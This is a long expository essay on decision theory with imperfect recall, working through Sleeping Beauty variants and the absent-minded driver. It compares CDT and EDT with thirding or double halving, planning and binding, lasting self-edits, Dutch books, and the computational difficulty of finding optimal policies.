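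A Beauty who is unsure whether she will press A or B can average over the rows. If she has credence q that she will always press A and 1 − q that she will always press B, keeping her pair is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. She would pay up to 1 − q for the binding.

Changing her credence rule would not help. She is certain to wake twice, so thirding and double halving both give her a credence of 1/2 that it is Monday, and she would make the same choice under CDT either way. But she could change to EDT with double halving, which selects A here. An EDT Beauty expects any lottery she chooses now to apply to both awakenings, so she chooses p = 1, where V reaches its maximum of 2. The change would be free.

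### When the awakenings look different

As with the green and grey buttons, the EDT Beauty loses this advantage if Monday's room is always red and Tuesday's always blue. If she presses A with probability p in the red room and r in the blue room, the value of her policy is 2pr + (1 − p)(1 − r). If she expects to press B in the blue room, then r = 0, so pressing A in the red room is worth 0 and pressing B is worth 1. She reasons the same way in the blue room, so she can settle on B in both and would pay up to 1 on Sunday to bind herself to A.

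Tewolde and colleagues suggest picturing this as a game in which each state of evidence is a separate player and all players receive the same payoff. The policies that EDT with double halving can accept are then the Nash equilibria, the combinations in which no player gains by changing alone. The red-room player and the blue-room player would both be better off with A, but neither can bring it about alone.

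Beauty could still avoid the problem if she treated her choice in one room as evidence of her choice in the other. If she pressed A in the red room, she would then expect to press A in the blue room too. This reasoning does no harm here because both rooms occur in every run, so seeing the red room rules nothing out. But in the game with the three-sided coin, the same reasoning led her to press the worse button.

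The two matched pairs can also fall short by different amounts in the same problem. In an example from Tewolde and colleagues, an agent chooses L, C or R. If it chooses L, it faces the same choice again and cannot tell that this is the second time. Afterwards it may have to choose between X and Y. The payoff is 5 for L, then R, then X; 1 for R, then Y; and 0 for any other sequence.

The best policy is to choose L or R with equal probability and then X. It produces the winning sequence a quarter of the time, so it is worth 5/4. A CDT thirder that expects to choose C and then X gets nothing, but it will not deviate, because winning the 5 takes both an L and an R and a single deviation supplies only one. An EDT double halver would switch from C to choosing L or R with equal probability. But if it expects to choose R and then Y, it gets 1 and keeps that policy, because it could improve only by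 changing its choices at both states of evidence. To bind itself to the best policy, the CDT agent would pay up to 5/4 if it would otherwise follow its worst ratifiable policy, C and then X. The EDT agent would pay up to 1/4 if it would otherwise choose R and then Y.

### A remembered plan

So far Beauty has had no basis for her expectations about her other awakening. If she can make a plan on Sunday and remember it, she has a reason to expect one policy instead of another.

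In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) distinguish what the driver should consider at the planning stage from what he should consider at the action stage. A policy is planning-optimal if it is ex ante optimal, and action-optimal if it is ratifiable for a CDT thirder. The two stages call for different calculations, but Aumann and colleagues find them consistent because every planning-optimal policy is also action-optimal.

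The converse can fail, as it does for always pressing B. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, quote the answer Aumann and colleagues give to this problem. Because the driver is absent-minded, he can coordinate his choices only before he sets out. Once he is driving, he knows he will reason the same way at both intersections, but he cannot infer from this which of several action-optimal policies he will follow.

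In the A/B game, Beauty can plan on Sunday to press A. The drug erases her memory of waking but not of Sunday, so she remembers the plan at both awakenings. Let q be her credence that she follows the plan at the other awakening. Pressing A is worth 2q and pressing B is worth 1 − q, so she carries out the plan if q is above 1/3. She has good reason for a much higher q, and therefore for pressing A, because she knows that she remembers the same plan and faces the same choice both times.

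With a trusted plan, keeping the pair is worth the full 2, and neither binding a policy nor rewriting can add to that. The plan is also consistent with CDT. Making it on Sunday affects what Beauty later remembers, expects and does, and a CDT agent can value making it for those effects.

It is enough for Beauty to remember the letter A; she does not need to remember why she chose the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that someone may be unable to memorise a detailed situation report but still remember its conclusion. They compare this to an officer in the field who cannot describe the enemy's position to the artillery but can tell them whether to open fire.

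*Remarks on the absentminded driver* (2003) reaches a similar verdict by a somewhat different analysis. It accepts that the driver evaluates his strategy differently once he is on the road, even though he expected this change in his circumstances. But it concludes that the new evaluation only appears to give him a reason to abandon the strategy.

In *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*, Halpern and Pass define an equilibrium in which players choose their strategies before the game and are then committed to them. This in effect assumes that every player binds itself. The plan that Aumann and colleagues describe needs no such commitment, because the driver remains free to depart from it but doesn't want to.

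Piccione and Rubinstein consider these assumptions plausible but see no compelling reason to regard them as the only correct ones. The usual description of a decision problem lists the choices, the payoffs and what the agent can tell apart, but not whether the agent has a chance to plan. In his reply to their original paper, Itzhak Gilboa leaves planning out and models the driver as two independent agents, each equally likely to act first. His game has an equilibrium in which one agent always exits and the other always continues, with an average payoff of 2. The original driver cannot achieve this because he cannot give himself different instructions for two intersections that look the same.

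### When a plan is not enough

An agent that comes into existence during the experiment has no Sunday on which to plan. Other agents may have planned and then lost the record. Wei Dai, in an essay also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, asks why the driver does not remember or recompute the planning-optimal decision at each intersection and carry it out. Beauty can recompute the best policy and find that it is always to press A. But if she remains a CDT agent and expects to press B at the other awakening, she will still press B. She would need a different decision rule to act on the recomputed policy regardless of that expectation. Dai notes that an updateless agent does essentially this in problems like the driver's.

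Even an updateless agent may need a shared record if two policies tie. Suppose that pressing B twice also pays 2. Both pure policies are then optimal, and Beauty can't work out which one she follows at her other awakening by recomputing. If she tosses a separate coin at each awakening, she gets 1 on average instead of 2. A note from Sunday with one letter on it would be worth up to 1 to her, and so would a fixed rule for breaking ties.

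Beauty may also remember the plan without trusting it. If she knows that she often abandons her plans, her credence that she follows this one at the other awakening might be only 1/4. Pressing A is then worth 1/2 and pressing B 3/4, so she presses B. She reasons the same way at both awakenings and gets 1. Binding is worth more than planning to such an agent, because it removes the choice that her distrust would affect.

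In other problems the best available plan is not ratifiable, so she would want to depart from it even if she trusted it completely. This can happen when she cannot randomise independently at each awakening. Dai points out that if the driver may not randomise at all, he has no action-optimal policy. When he plans to continue, the original puzzle arises and he prefers to exit. When he plans to exit, he can be sure he is at the first intersection, and continuing looks worth 4 instead of 0. His best plan is still to continue, which yields 1, so if he would otherwise exit, he should be willing to pay up to 1 in the bar to bind himself to continuing.

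In Conitzer's *Three Awakenings*, a CDT Beauty who must do the same thing every day presses right even if she remembers planning to press left, so the plan doesn't raise her payoff of $100. Binding herself to press left would raise it to $200.

If agents can randomise independently, a ratifiable policy always exists, though it may be a poor one. Tewolde and colleagues confirm this for a single agent. In *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) extend the method of checking single departures to games with several players and prove that every finite game has an equilibrium of this kind.

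### Finding the best policy

A plan, a binding or a rewrite can deliver V* only if someone finds a policy that achieves it. In the A/B game this takes one line of algebra, but larger problems can be much harder. Tewolde and colleagues write the value of a policy as a polynomial whose variables are the probabilities of each act in each state of evidence. Finding a policy is then a different task under each of the three standards.

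| Standard | What the policy must achieve | Difficulty of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Ex ante optimal | The global maximum of V | NP-hard, and hard even to approximate |
| Ratifiable for EDT with double halving | The maximum over the probabilities at each state of evidence, with the rest held fixed | Hard to approximate in general |
| Ratifiable for CDT with thirding | A Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) point, where no small change raises V to first order | CLS-complete to approximate, under a mild condition |

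A policy that meets one standard in the table also meets those below it. So finding a policy for CDT with thirding is never harder than finding one for EDT with double halving, and that is never harder than finding an optimal policy.

The first two standards are hard to approximate in the sense that, unless NP = ZPP, no method can come as close to the target as one asks in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem and the accuracy required. Tewolde and colleagues prove this. NP = ZPP would mean that randomised algorithms could solve every problem in NP without error in polynomial time on average. The result for optimal policies holds even when the agent has only one state of evidence. In that case EDT with double halving accepts only optimal policies, so the same difficulty applies to it.

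CLS (Continuous Local Search) is a class of problems that includes many tasks of gradual improvement. No known fast method solves all of them, but they are probably easier than NP-hard problems, since none can be NP-hard unless NP = co-NP. The result for CDT with thirding concerns policies that are ratifiable to within a tiny error. It applies when one can easily calculate a minimum for how often the agent has each state of evidence, if it ever has it, as in Sleeping Beauty problems and the absent-minded driver. When the agent never has the same evidence twice, the two matched pairs accept the same policies, and the search is CLS-complete for both.

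These results lower the value of a rewrite. An updateless successor has to find the global maximum, which is the hardest of the three tasks. If it cannot, rewriting is worth only as much as the best policy it finds, minus the cost. Binding has the same limit, since Beauty can bind herself only to a policy she has found.

A CDT thirder with time to plan can do as well as either. She can start from the best policy she knows and improve it in small steps that each raise V. The search leads towards a KKT point, where she has no wish to depart from her policy. If she remembers and trusts the result, she gets at least as much as she would have by binding herself to the policy she started from.

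Her average payoff depends on whether she searches once on Sunday or separately each time she wakes. In the A/B game, a search by small steps leads to A from any starting value of p above 1/3 and to B from any value below it. Suppose she picks the starting value uniformly at random. If she searches once on Sunday and plans accordingly, she ends up with A two times in three and averages 5/3. If she runs a separate search at each awakening and acts on the result, she presses A once and B once four times in nine, and averages only 1.

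Beauty may also find it hard to tell whether she needs to change at all. To be sure that EDT with double halving is good enough, she would want to know that every policy it accepts reaches some target value, and Tewolde and colleagues prove that deciding this is NP-hard. They also ask whether the easier search favours CDT with thirding, at least for some purposes, and leave the question open. Their results concern worst cases, so a particular agent may face only problems it can solve easily.

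### A Dutch book against CDT with thirding

Briggs proved that neither matched pair is open to a Dutch book of simple bets on the coin. Korzukhin (2020), in *A Dutch book for CDT thirders*, nevertheless gives a Dutch book against CDT with thirding in a generalised Sleeping Beauty problem. Briggs had already given a Dutch book against thirders who follow EDT, so Korzukhin argues that thirders lose under either decision theory and that Beauty should be a halver. Christopher Hitchcock had given a Dutch book against halvers who follow CDT in 2004. Korzukhin combines it with the new argument and concludes that CDT fails under either credence rule.

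This is compatible with the theorem that every ex ante optimal policy is ratifiable for a CDT thirder. An agent that refuses every bet in a Dutch book loses nothing, so the best policy cannot have a negative value. Where the theorem applies, a CDT thirder can follow that policy without wanting to deviate from it. She can therefore lose to a Dutch book only if the losing policy is also ratifiable and she settles on it, or if the problem violates one of the theorem's assumptions.

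Subtracting 2 from every payoff in the A/B game makes it an example of a bad ratifiable policy. Pressing A twice then yields 0, pressing B twice yields −1, and pressing one of each yields −2. A CDT Beauty who expects to press B does so both times and loses 1 for certain. She would avoid this loss if she remembered a plan to press A.

*Three Awakenings* violates an assumption if Beauty cannot randomise independently. If we subtract $200 from every payoff, always pressing left breaks even, but she still presses right every time and loses $100 for certain. Having a plan does not protect her from this loss.

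Korzukhin blames such losses on CDT's sensitivity to epistemically impossible outcomes, which the agent is certain will not occur. This diagnosis fits *Three Awakenings* well. Beauty knows she will never receive the $300 that the original game pays for pressing right exactly once, but it still draws her away from pressing left. If she can randomise independently, the best policy gives that outcome a positive probability, and the theorem applies again.

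The argument for halving is weaker than the argument against CDT. Conitzer's Dutch book works against halvers who follow EDT, and Hitchcock's works against those who follow CDT, so halvers can lose under either theory. A defender of halving could reply that Conitzer's case depends on treating an act as evidence about choices made with different information, but she would then have to explain why Beauty should ignore that evidence when she reasons so similarly in the two situations.

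CDT also has a defence. The blog post *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* considers a CDT agent and her partner, who also follows CDT. Someone can exploit them by offering each a box to open. Given what her partner does, the agent would have expected to lose $15 by leaving her box closed, so opening it was rational. The post argues that this Dutch book reveals no inconsistency in her attitudes, although Dutch books are supposed to reveal one. A Beauty who presses B in the A/B game with costs could say the same, since pressing A on one day alone would have cost her 2 instead of 1. But on Sunday she can still change what she does on both days, and if she expects to press B, she would pay up to 1 to make that change.

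## Editing one's policy partway through

On Sunday, Beauty knows where she is in the experiment. But if she gets the chance to edit her rules after she wakes, she has to judge the edit without knowing which awakening this is or how much of the experiment the edit will cover. The absent-minded driver has the same difficulty when he stops at an intersection and reconsiders his whole policy instead of a single act.

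### Re-planning at an intersection

Suppose the driver has planned to continue with probability 2/3, his best policy in advance, and now reaches an intersection. As a thirder, he has a credence of 3/5 that it is the first. He considers switching to some other probability p and keeping to it for the rest of the trip. From the first intersection, the new policy is worth 4p − 3p², as it was in the bar. From the second it is worth 4(1 − p) + p, or 4 − 3p. Weighting these by his credences gives

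3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p) = 1.6 + 1.2p − 1.8p².

At p = 2/3 this comes to 1.6. It reaches its maximum of 1.8 at p = 1/3, so he seems to gain 0.2 by switching. But he reasons the same way at every intersection, and every trip takes him to the first one. If he switches there, he uses p = 1/3 for the whole trip. Before the trip, that policy is worth only 1, compared with 4/3 for his original plan.

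Switching at the first intersection lowers his expected payoff from 4/3 to 1, while switching at the second raises it from 2 to 3. With credence 3/5 that he is at the first and 2/5 that he is at the second, the possible gain of 1 outweighs the possible loss of 1/3. But a driver who always switches at the first intersection has already switched by the time he reaches the second, so he takes the loss on every trip and never gets the gain.

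His credences also go out of date when he switches. If he continues with probability 1/3, he reaches the second intersection on only a third of his trips, so his credence that he is at the first should be 3/4. Given that credence, the best policy is p = 1/2. In general, a driver who expects to continue with probability p would want to switch to 2/3 − p/2. Starting from 2/3, repeated revisions take him to 1/3, 1/2 and 5/12, and they converge on 4/9.

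Piccione and Rubinstein call a strategy time consistent if the agent never reaches a point where some other strategy for the remainder has a higher expected payoff. The driver's only time-consistent strategy is to exit with probability 5/9. If he adopted it in the bar, his expected payoff would be 32/27, or about 1.19, which is less than he would expect from the best plan.

As Piccione and Rubinstein note, changing the credence rule does not remove the conflict. With double halving, the driver's credence in the first intersection is 2/3, and he would switch to p = 5/12. He values that at about 1.68, compared with 1.56 for his plan. He would keep the plan only if he were certain of being at the first intersection.

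These calculations hold the driver's credence fixed while he compares policies. A commenter on Wei Dai's essay *The Absent-Minded Driver* lets the credence vary with p, as a thirder who follows EDT would. The expected payoff becomes (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p), which is highest at about p = 0.53. The commenter points out that this formula counts the payoff from a trip through both intersections twice, although the driver receives it only once.

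### What a driver controls

*Games and Economic Behavior* published Piccione and Rubinstein's paper in 1997 alongside several replies, which differ mainly on what the driver controls when he reaches an intersection.

In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry argue that a driver at one intersection controls only what he does there, not what happens at the other intersection, "where he isn't". They add that he knows he will reason the same way at both. A driver who follows their advice compares single acts, as a CDT thirder does, and so keeps his plan.

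Itzhak Gilboa models the driver as two agents, each of whom takes the other's behaviour as given, so the same restriction is part of the problem itself. Lipman (1997), in *More Absentmindedness*, considers this essentially the same argument as that of Aumann and his co-authors. *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability* (2025) formalises Gilboa's version as a problem with perfect recall, in which the agents are uncertain but forget nothing.

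*Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall* (Battigalli 1997) gives the agent slightly more control, letting it change both its present act and its plans for situations that the original plan would never have led to. Joseph Halpern lets the driver revise the whole policy, but only on his first visit to an intersection. Lipman describes an approach in which the driver assumes that whatever strategy he picks now, he will follow it at this intersection and any later one.

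| Assumption | What the driver controls at an intersection | Chance of continuing that he would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Aumann, Hart and Perry | This act | 2/3 |
| Gilboa | This act, as one of two agents | 2/3 |
| Battigalli | This act, and acts in situations the plan rules out | 2/3 |
| Halpern | The whole policy, on the first visit only | 2/3 |
| The approach Lipman describes | This act and all later ones | 4/9 |

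Aumann and his co-authors called control over later acts a "mysterious psychic process". Piccione and Rubinstein reply by asking what mysterious process convinces the driver that changing his act now is a single event that gives no evidence of what he will do later in identical circumstances. An evidential decision theorist would ask the same question.

They also suggest that the paradox may arise because expected utility theory doesn't apply here. In Leonard Savage's theory of rational choice, a state of the world doesn't depend on what the agent does. But whether the driver is at the second intersection depends on what he did at the first, and he made that choice by the same reasoning he is using now. They still regard committing to the policy that is best in advance as obviously the right norm, but they leave the paradox unresolved. Lipman likewise rejects the view that there is one true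 way to model what an agent with imperfect recall perceives.

Piccione and Rubinstein agree with Ken Binmore that the right approach will stay mysterious until theorists have satisfactory algorithmic models of the players. If the agent is a program, much of the dispute becomes a question about its code, which determines how long an edit lasts and whether a later instance can change it. Wei Dai guesses that Aumann and his co-authors may have missed a simpler solution partly because they were not thinking of an AI that can modify itself to use any decision theory.

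If an edit persists, the driver no longer controls only his current act. At the first intersection, he can rewrite the program that will determine what he does at the second. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023) accepts that the driver controls only the current act, but in its diagrams an absent-minded agent has one decision rule that governs both of its decisions. A rewrite changes that rule and so can affect both decisions, while changing one decision doesn't affect the other.

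Their second observation still holds. If the driver has a reason to make the edit at this intersection, he has the same reason at the other one, provided he faces the choice there too.

### Three kinds of edit

Whether the driver should edit his policy depends on whether he can expect to face the choice again and whether his later self will override the edit. The division below into revisable, one-time and lasting edits does not come from the 1997 papers, and neither do the calculations for each kind, except where a source is named.

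**Revisable edits.** Suppose the driver can write a new probability into his program, but at the next intersection he will again write in whatever he then considers best. The edit affects only what he does at the current intersection. If he expects to choose 2/3 at the other intersection, exiting and continuing are both worth 1.6, so he gains nothing by changing the probability. The ex ante optimal policy therefore remains ratifiable.

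The calculation that favoured p = 1/3 assumed that the new policy would last. Piccione and Rubinstein themselves call it naive to expect this when the agent knows it can revise the plan again. Lambert and colleagues credit Uzi Segal with a similar description, in which the agent can reoptimise its plan at any time but cannot commit to the new one. They defend this as a principle for choosing single acts, though they accept that some situations call for more control over future acts.

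An edit is revisable in this sense only if the later self makes a fresh choice about whether to keep it. Permission to change it is not enough, because the edit lasts if he leaves whatever program he finds in place.

**One-time edits.** Suppose instead that the driver gets one chance to change his program and cannot undo the change later. If he knows that this chance comes only at the first intersection, he knows where he is when it comes. He then values each policy at 4p − 3p², as he did in the bar, and keeps p = 2/3. If he knows that the chance comes only at the second, he changes the program to exit and gets 4.

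A coin toss before the trip might instead determine the intersection at which he gets the chance. Under his original plan, he gets it at the first intersection on half of his trips and at the second on a third of them. His credence that he is at the first is therefore 3/5, and he again calculates that switching to p = 1/3 raises the value from 1.6 to 1.8. This time he is right to switch, because his average payoff over all trips rises from 4/3 to 3/2. He loses an average of 1/3 on the half of trips where he switches at the first intersection and gains an average of 1 on the third of trips where he switches at the second, for a net gain of 1/6 per trip.

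The credences and the apparent gain are the same as in the re-planning puzzle. The driver gains by switching now because he gets at most one chance to switch per trip, so editing at the first intersection does not take away a gain he could have made at the second.

Piccione and Rubinstein describe a test in which the driver can make a lasting edit to his policy at any intersection. At each intersection he runs a program that computes the rational policy. He can type Y to carry out its output, or N to erase the program and install another that continues with a fixed probability at every intersection from then on. Intuitively, a rational driver should type Y whatever that probability is. But if the program's output is p = 2/3 and he believes he would have typed Y at any earlier intersection, he calculates that he would gain by typing N for every replacement probability between 0 and 2/3.

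They note that p = 4/9 is the only output the driver would never want to replace in this test, but that it is easy to find other tests it fails. One such test compares single acts. With p = 4/9, the driver's credence that he is at the first intersection is 9/13, so continuing now is worth about 2.15 and exiting about 1.23.

To see where the reasoning goes wrong, suppose that typing N installs p = 1/3, and let e be the probability that he types N whenever he has the choice. Typing N at the first intersection is worth 1. If he types Y there, he goes on with probability 2/3, and at the second intersection N is worth 3 and Y is worth 2. Judged in the bar, his policy for using the keyboard is worth

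e + (1 − e) × 2/3 × (2 + e) = 4/3 + e/3 − 2e²/3.

| Chance of typing N | Credence in first intersection when he has the choice | Value of Y now | Value of N now | Value in the bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/5 | 8/5 | 9/5 | 4/3 |
| 1/4 | 2/3 | 5/3 | 5/3 | 11/8 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The driver in the top row correctly calculates that typing N very occasionally would raise his average payoff if he otherwise never typed it. His mistake is to rely on that calculation at every intersection. He assumes that he makes no other edits, but relying on the calculation every time makes that assumption false and puts him in the bottom row.

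If he takes his other edits into account, he settles on typing N a quarter of the time. This is the best policy as judged from the bar, and it is ratifiable for a CDT thirder, as the general theorem requires once the choice between Y and N counts as an act in the problem. The reply by Aumann and his co-authors therefore still applies in a modified form. Typing N may determine what the driver does at both intersections, but he controls only this keypress and must take any other as given. A double halver who follows EDT also types N a quarter of the time, because she chooses one lottery for every occasion when she has the choice.

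If the driver cannot randomise, he has no stable answer. If he expects always to type Y, he prefers N. If he expects always to type N, he can be sure that he is at the first intersection, because otherwise he would no longer have the choice, and so he prefers Y. Piccione and Rubinstein suggest making sense of Halpern's assumption through a similar inference, in which the driver takes his wish to change the plan as a sign that this is his first opportunity. They object that he should then also draw a conclusion from his unwillingness to change it, and that this unwillingness gives him no reason to rule out the second intersection. If he would type N every time, he should be willing, while in the bar, to pay up to 1/3 to disable the key.

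*Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025) describes a committee that acts like an absent-minded agent because its mandate doesn't let it adjust its answers to the time remaining, even though its members know the date. If the other side understands the mandate, this rigidity helps the committee hold out for a better offer. If members could amend the mandate during the talks, they would have to consider their other chances to amend it, and they might also lose this bargaining advantage.

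### The price of a lasting edit for Beauty

The same mistake changes what Beauty will pay for her ticket, which costs x and pays 1 if the coin landed tails. Suppose her program refuses every ticket, and at each awakening she can change it to buy this ticket and all later ones. A thirder gives credence 1/3 to each of the three possible awakenings. If she ignores the edits she would make at other awakenings, she values the change at

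1/3 × (−x) + 1/3 × 2(1 − x) + 1/3 × (1 − x) = 1 − 4x/3.

She is therefore willing to edit at any price up to 3/4, although the break-even price on Sunday is 2/3. This figure also does not come from the literature. At a price of 0.70, she expects to gain about 0.07 from the edit, but if she makes it whenever she can, she loses an average of 0.05 per experiment.

The last term in the sum causes the error. It counts the profit from starting to buy on Tuesday, but if she edits at every opportunity, she will already have started on Monday. Without that term, the other two terms balance at exactly 2/3. She also reaches 2/3 if the edit covers only the ticket in front of her, or if she can make the edit only on Monday and knows this.

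The mistake gets worse with more awakenings. If tails brings ten awakenings, she would edit at any price up to 55/56, or about 0.98, while the correct limit is about 0.91. An EDT double halver avoids the mistake because she compares editing at every opportunity with never editing, so her limit in the original problem is still 2/3.

Like the driver, a thirder who takes her other edits into account can gain from the option to edit if she randomises. At 0.70, her best policy is to make the edit with probability 1/3 whenever she is free to, which gains her about 0.017 per experiment.

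### Offers to end the trip

Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern noticed a related problem with offers to quit. In the bar, the driver considers 4/3 a fair price for giving up the trip. Once he reaches an intersection, he values the trip at 1.6 and refuses 4/3, although he always knew he would get there. Lipman thinks Gilboa's version resolves this puzzle very clearly. When the two agents both continue with probability 2/3, each acts on 5/6 of trips. On the remaining sixth, the other agent goes first and exits, which pays nothing. An agent that learns it is its turn can rule out those trips, so its expected payoff rises to 4/3 divided by 5/6, which is 1.6.

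The higher figure can still lead the driver to turn down a good offer. Suppose the payoffs are in dollars and someone at every intersection offers him $1.50 to end the trip. If he expects to refuse at the other intersection, he compares $1.50 with $1.60 and refuses. He then averages $1.33 per trip, when he could have taken $1.50 at the first intersection every time.

Always accepting is ratifiable too. A driver who expects to accept every time knows that he is at the first intersection. If he refused, he would have a 2/3 chance of reaching the second and accepting $1.50 there, which is worth $1.00, less than he gets by accepting now. He has two ratifiable policies, one better than the other, as Beauty had in the A/B game. If he made a plan in the bar and remembered it on the road, he would choose the better one. In the keyboard test, by contrast, never typing N was not ratifiable.

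### Edits that carry information

Battigalli gives an example in which the agent has a good reason to want a lasting edit. A woman can take 3 immediately or play a game of chance. If she plays, she sees a random move, l or r with equal probability, and can then leave with 2 or go down. If she goes down, she forgets what she saw and chooses left or right. Left pays 5 if the move was l, right pays 6 if it was r, and the wrong choice leaves her with nothing.

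The agent's best plan is to play, leave after l, go down after r, and then choose right, which pays 4 on average. But when she sees l, she would rather go down and choose left, which would pay 5 instead of 2. By Piccione and Rubinstein's test, the plan is therefore time inconsistent.

Battigalli objects that she cannot carry out this change. After going down, she will not remember departing from the plan, so she will assume that the move was r and choose right. The change would work only if she could alter her later beliefs, and he argues that a description of the problem should include any such ability. His own test assumes that she follows the original plan at every point it could still reach. Every optimal plan passes, but so do some inferior ones, such as the plan to go down after l, leave after r, and choose left, which averages only 3.50.

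The ability to edit her later choice would be such an addition. If she could change "right" to "left" after seeing l, she would get 5 in that case and 6 after r, for an average of 5.50. She would approve of this edit both beforehand and when making it, because she knows what she has seen and can see it only once. She doesn't need to remember the random move if the edited program makes the correct choice for her.

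The driver could gain even more from an edit that his later self can see. He could mark his program at the first intersection and continue, then exit at the second when he sees the mark, getting 4 on every trip. Piccione and Rubinstein rule this out in the original problem by assuming that the driver has no external help in keeping track of where he is.

Even if he cannot inspect the program, a lasting edit makes his behaviour depend slightly on his position. When he types N a quarter of the time, the replacement program is running at 25% of first intersections and about 36% of second ones, because he has had more chances to install it by then. This makes him somewhat more likely to exit at the second intersection than at the first, which raises his average payoff to 11/8. If he continued with the same probability at both intersections, he could average at most 4/3.

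## Mismatched pairs and which half would be changed

EDT with thirding and CDT with double halving can each rule out the best policy, so an agent with either pair has a clearer reason to change than Beauty had in the A/B game. In that game she needed only a plan she could trust, but a Beauty with a mismatched pair can remember her plan perfectly and still want to depart from it when she wakes. She knows this on Sunday and can work out how much she will lose by it.

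### Two Dutch books

In Briggs's Dutch book against the EDT thirder, a bookie offers Beauty one bet on Sunday and another each time she wakes. The Sunday bet wins her $(15 + 2e) on heads and loses her $(15 − e) on tails, where e is a few cents. Each waking bet loses her $(20 − e) on heads and wins her $(5 + e) on tails. She knows the whole arrangement from the start.

The Sunday bet is worth 3e/2 to her, so she accepts it. When she wakes, her credence in tails is 2/3, and she expects to accept the waking bet twice if the coin landed tails. Anthony DiGiovanni gives her calculation in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*:

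1/3 × (−20 + e) + 2/3 × 2(5 + e) = 5e/3.

This is also positive, so she accepts every time. On heads she wins 15 + 2e and loses 20 − e. On tails she loses 15 − e and then wins 5 + e twice. Her total is −5 + 3e either way, a loss of nearly $5.

In Christopher Hitchcock's Dutch book against the CDT halver, the bets go the other way. On the Sunday bet, Beauty loses $(15 − 2e) on heads and wins $(15 + e) on tails. On the waking bet, she wins $(10 + e) on heads and loses $(10 − e) on tails. Her credence in each result is 1/2 and she counts only the current bet, so she values the waking bet at e and accepts. She accepts it twice on tails, so her total is again −5 + 3e on both heads and tails.

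| Beauty's rules | Value of Briggs's waking bet | Value of Hitchcock's waking bet |
|---|---|---|
| EDT with thirding | Just above 0 | −10.00 |
| CDT with double halving | −7.50 | Just above 0 |
| CDT with thirding | −3.33 | −3.33 |
| EDT with double halving | −5.00 | −5.00 |

The figures leave out e. Each mismatched pair accepts the bets in one of the Dutch books and refuses the waking bet in the other, while the matched pairs refuse the waking bet in both.

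Apart from a few cents, Briggs's waking bet is equivalent to buying 25 of the earlier tickets at 0.80 each, and Hitchcock's is equivalent to selling 20 of them at 0.50 each. The EDT thirder is indifferent at 0.80 and the CDT halver at 0.50, so the bookie only has to add those few cents to get each of them to accept.

The waking bets alone lose Beauty about $5 on average. The Sunday bet is slightly in her favour and otherwise only spreads the loss evenly over heads and tails, so refusing it would not help her.

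A Dutch book must also work against someone who knows which bets are coming. Joseph Halpern proposed one against thirders that fails this test, because the bookie can guarantee Beauty's loss only by misleading her. Apart from small adjustments, the Sunday bet wins $15 on heads and loses $15 on tails, and the later bet loses $20 on heads and wins $10 on tails. If the bookie offers the later bet only on Monday, Beauty can infer from the offer that it is Monday. Her credence in heads is then 1/2, and she refuses. If he offers it on Tuesday too, she finishes $5 ahead on tails.

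Hitchcock avoids this by having the bookie sleep and wake on the same schedule as Beauty, with his memory erased too. He therefore never knows more than she does and has to offer the same bet each time he wakes.

### What she would pay for a change

On Sunday, an EDT thirder who expects an offer of tickets at 0.75 would pay up to 0.125 for a device that stops her from buying. A CDT halver who expects an offer at 0.60 would pay up to 0.10 for a device that makes her buy. The sums are larger in the Dutch books. If e is 10 cents, either victim is certain to lose $4.70 if she keeps her rules, but gains $0.15 on average if she takes only the Sunday bet. She would therefore pay up to $4.85 to block the waking bets.

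The EDT thirder chooses badly only at prices between 2/3 and 4/5, and the CDT halver only at prices between 1/2 and 2/3. To change her response to one offer, the thirder would pay at most 0.20 and the halver at most 0.25. With ten awakenings on tails, these limits rise to about 0.45 and 2.25. The thirder's limit never exceeds 1/2, because she loses money only on heads, when she buys a single ticket that costs less than 1. The halver's limit grows without bound as awakenings are added on tails, because she turns down a profit at each one.

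Often she won't know the price in advance. Suppose the researchers draw it at random between 0 and 1 and use the same price at each awakening. A device that made her buy exactly when the price is below 2/3 would be worth 1/75 to the EDT thirder and 1/48 to the CDT halver. An expensive rewrite would be worth buying only if she expected many such offers.

The device also has to keep working if Beauty wants to switch it off once she is awake. At a price of 0.75, the awakened EDT thirder thinks the tickets are a bargain and would pay up to 0.05 at each awakening to switch it off. The CDT halver whose device makes her buy at 0.60 would pay up to 0.10 at each awakening to do the same. Changing one half of the pair avoids this conflict. If the EDT thirder becomes a double halver on Sunday, she wakes up agreeing that 0.75 is too much.

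### Four repairs for an EDT thirder

She can change her credence rule to double halving, change her decision rule to CDT, bind herself to refuse the waking bet, or become updateless. Each change prevents the loss in Briggs's Dutch book, so that loss gives her no reason to prefer one over another. The changes have different effects in other problems she may face.

| Repair | A/B game | Three-sided coin and two rooms | Newcomb's problem with a 75% accurate predictor | Request for $100 after tails |
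|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double halving, with EDT | Presses A | Presses right | Takes one box | Refuses |
| CDT, with thirding | Presses A or B | Presses left | Takes both boxes | Refuses |
| Binding against the waking bet | Presses A | Presses right | Takes one box | Refuses |
| Updateless rule | Presses A | Presses left | Takes one box | Pays |

Pressing A is best in the A/B game. Pressing left is best with the three-sided coin, by an average of 2/3. Conitzer's Dutch book against EDT relies on the same link between rooms that leads the EDT agent to press right, so changing her credence rule would not protect her from it.

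Cooper and colleagues give the figures for the less accurate predictor, who fills the opaque box with probability 0.75 if the agent takes one box and 0.25 if it takes both. Taking one box yields $750,000 on average, and taking both yields $251,000. The table assumes that the CDT agent is sure she is not a simulation inside the predictor.

Which half of the pair Beauty would change depends on which other problems she expects to face. If she expects to meet this predictor after the experiment, switching to CDT would save her $4.85 but cost her $499,000, so she would change her credence rule instead. If she expects the three-sided coin, switching to double halving would gain her nothing in that game and switching to CDT would gain her 2/3 per game, so she would change her decision rule.

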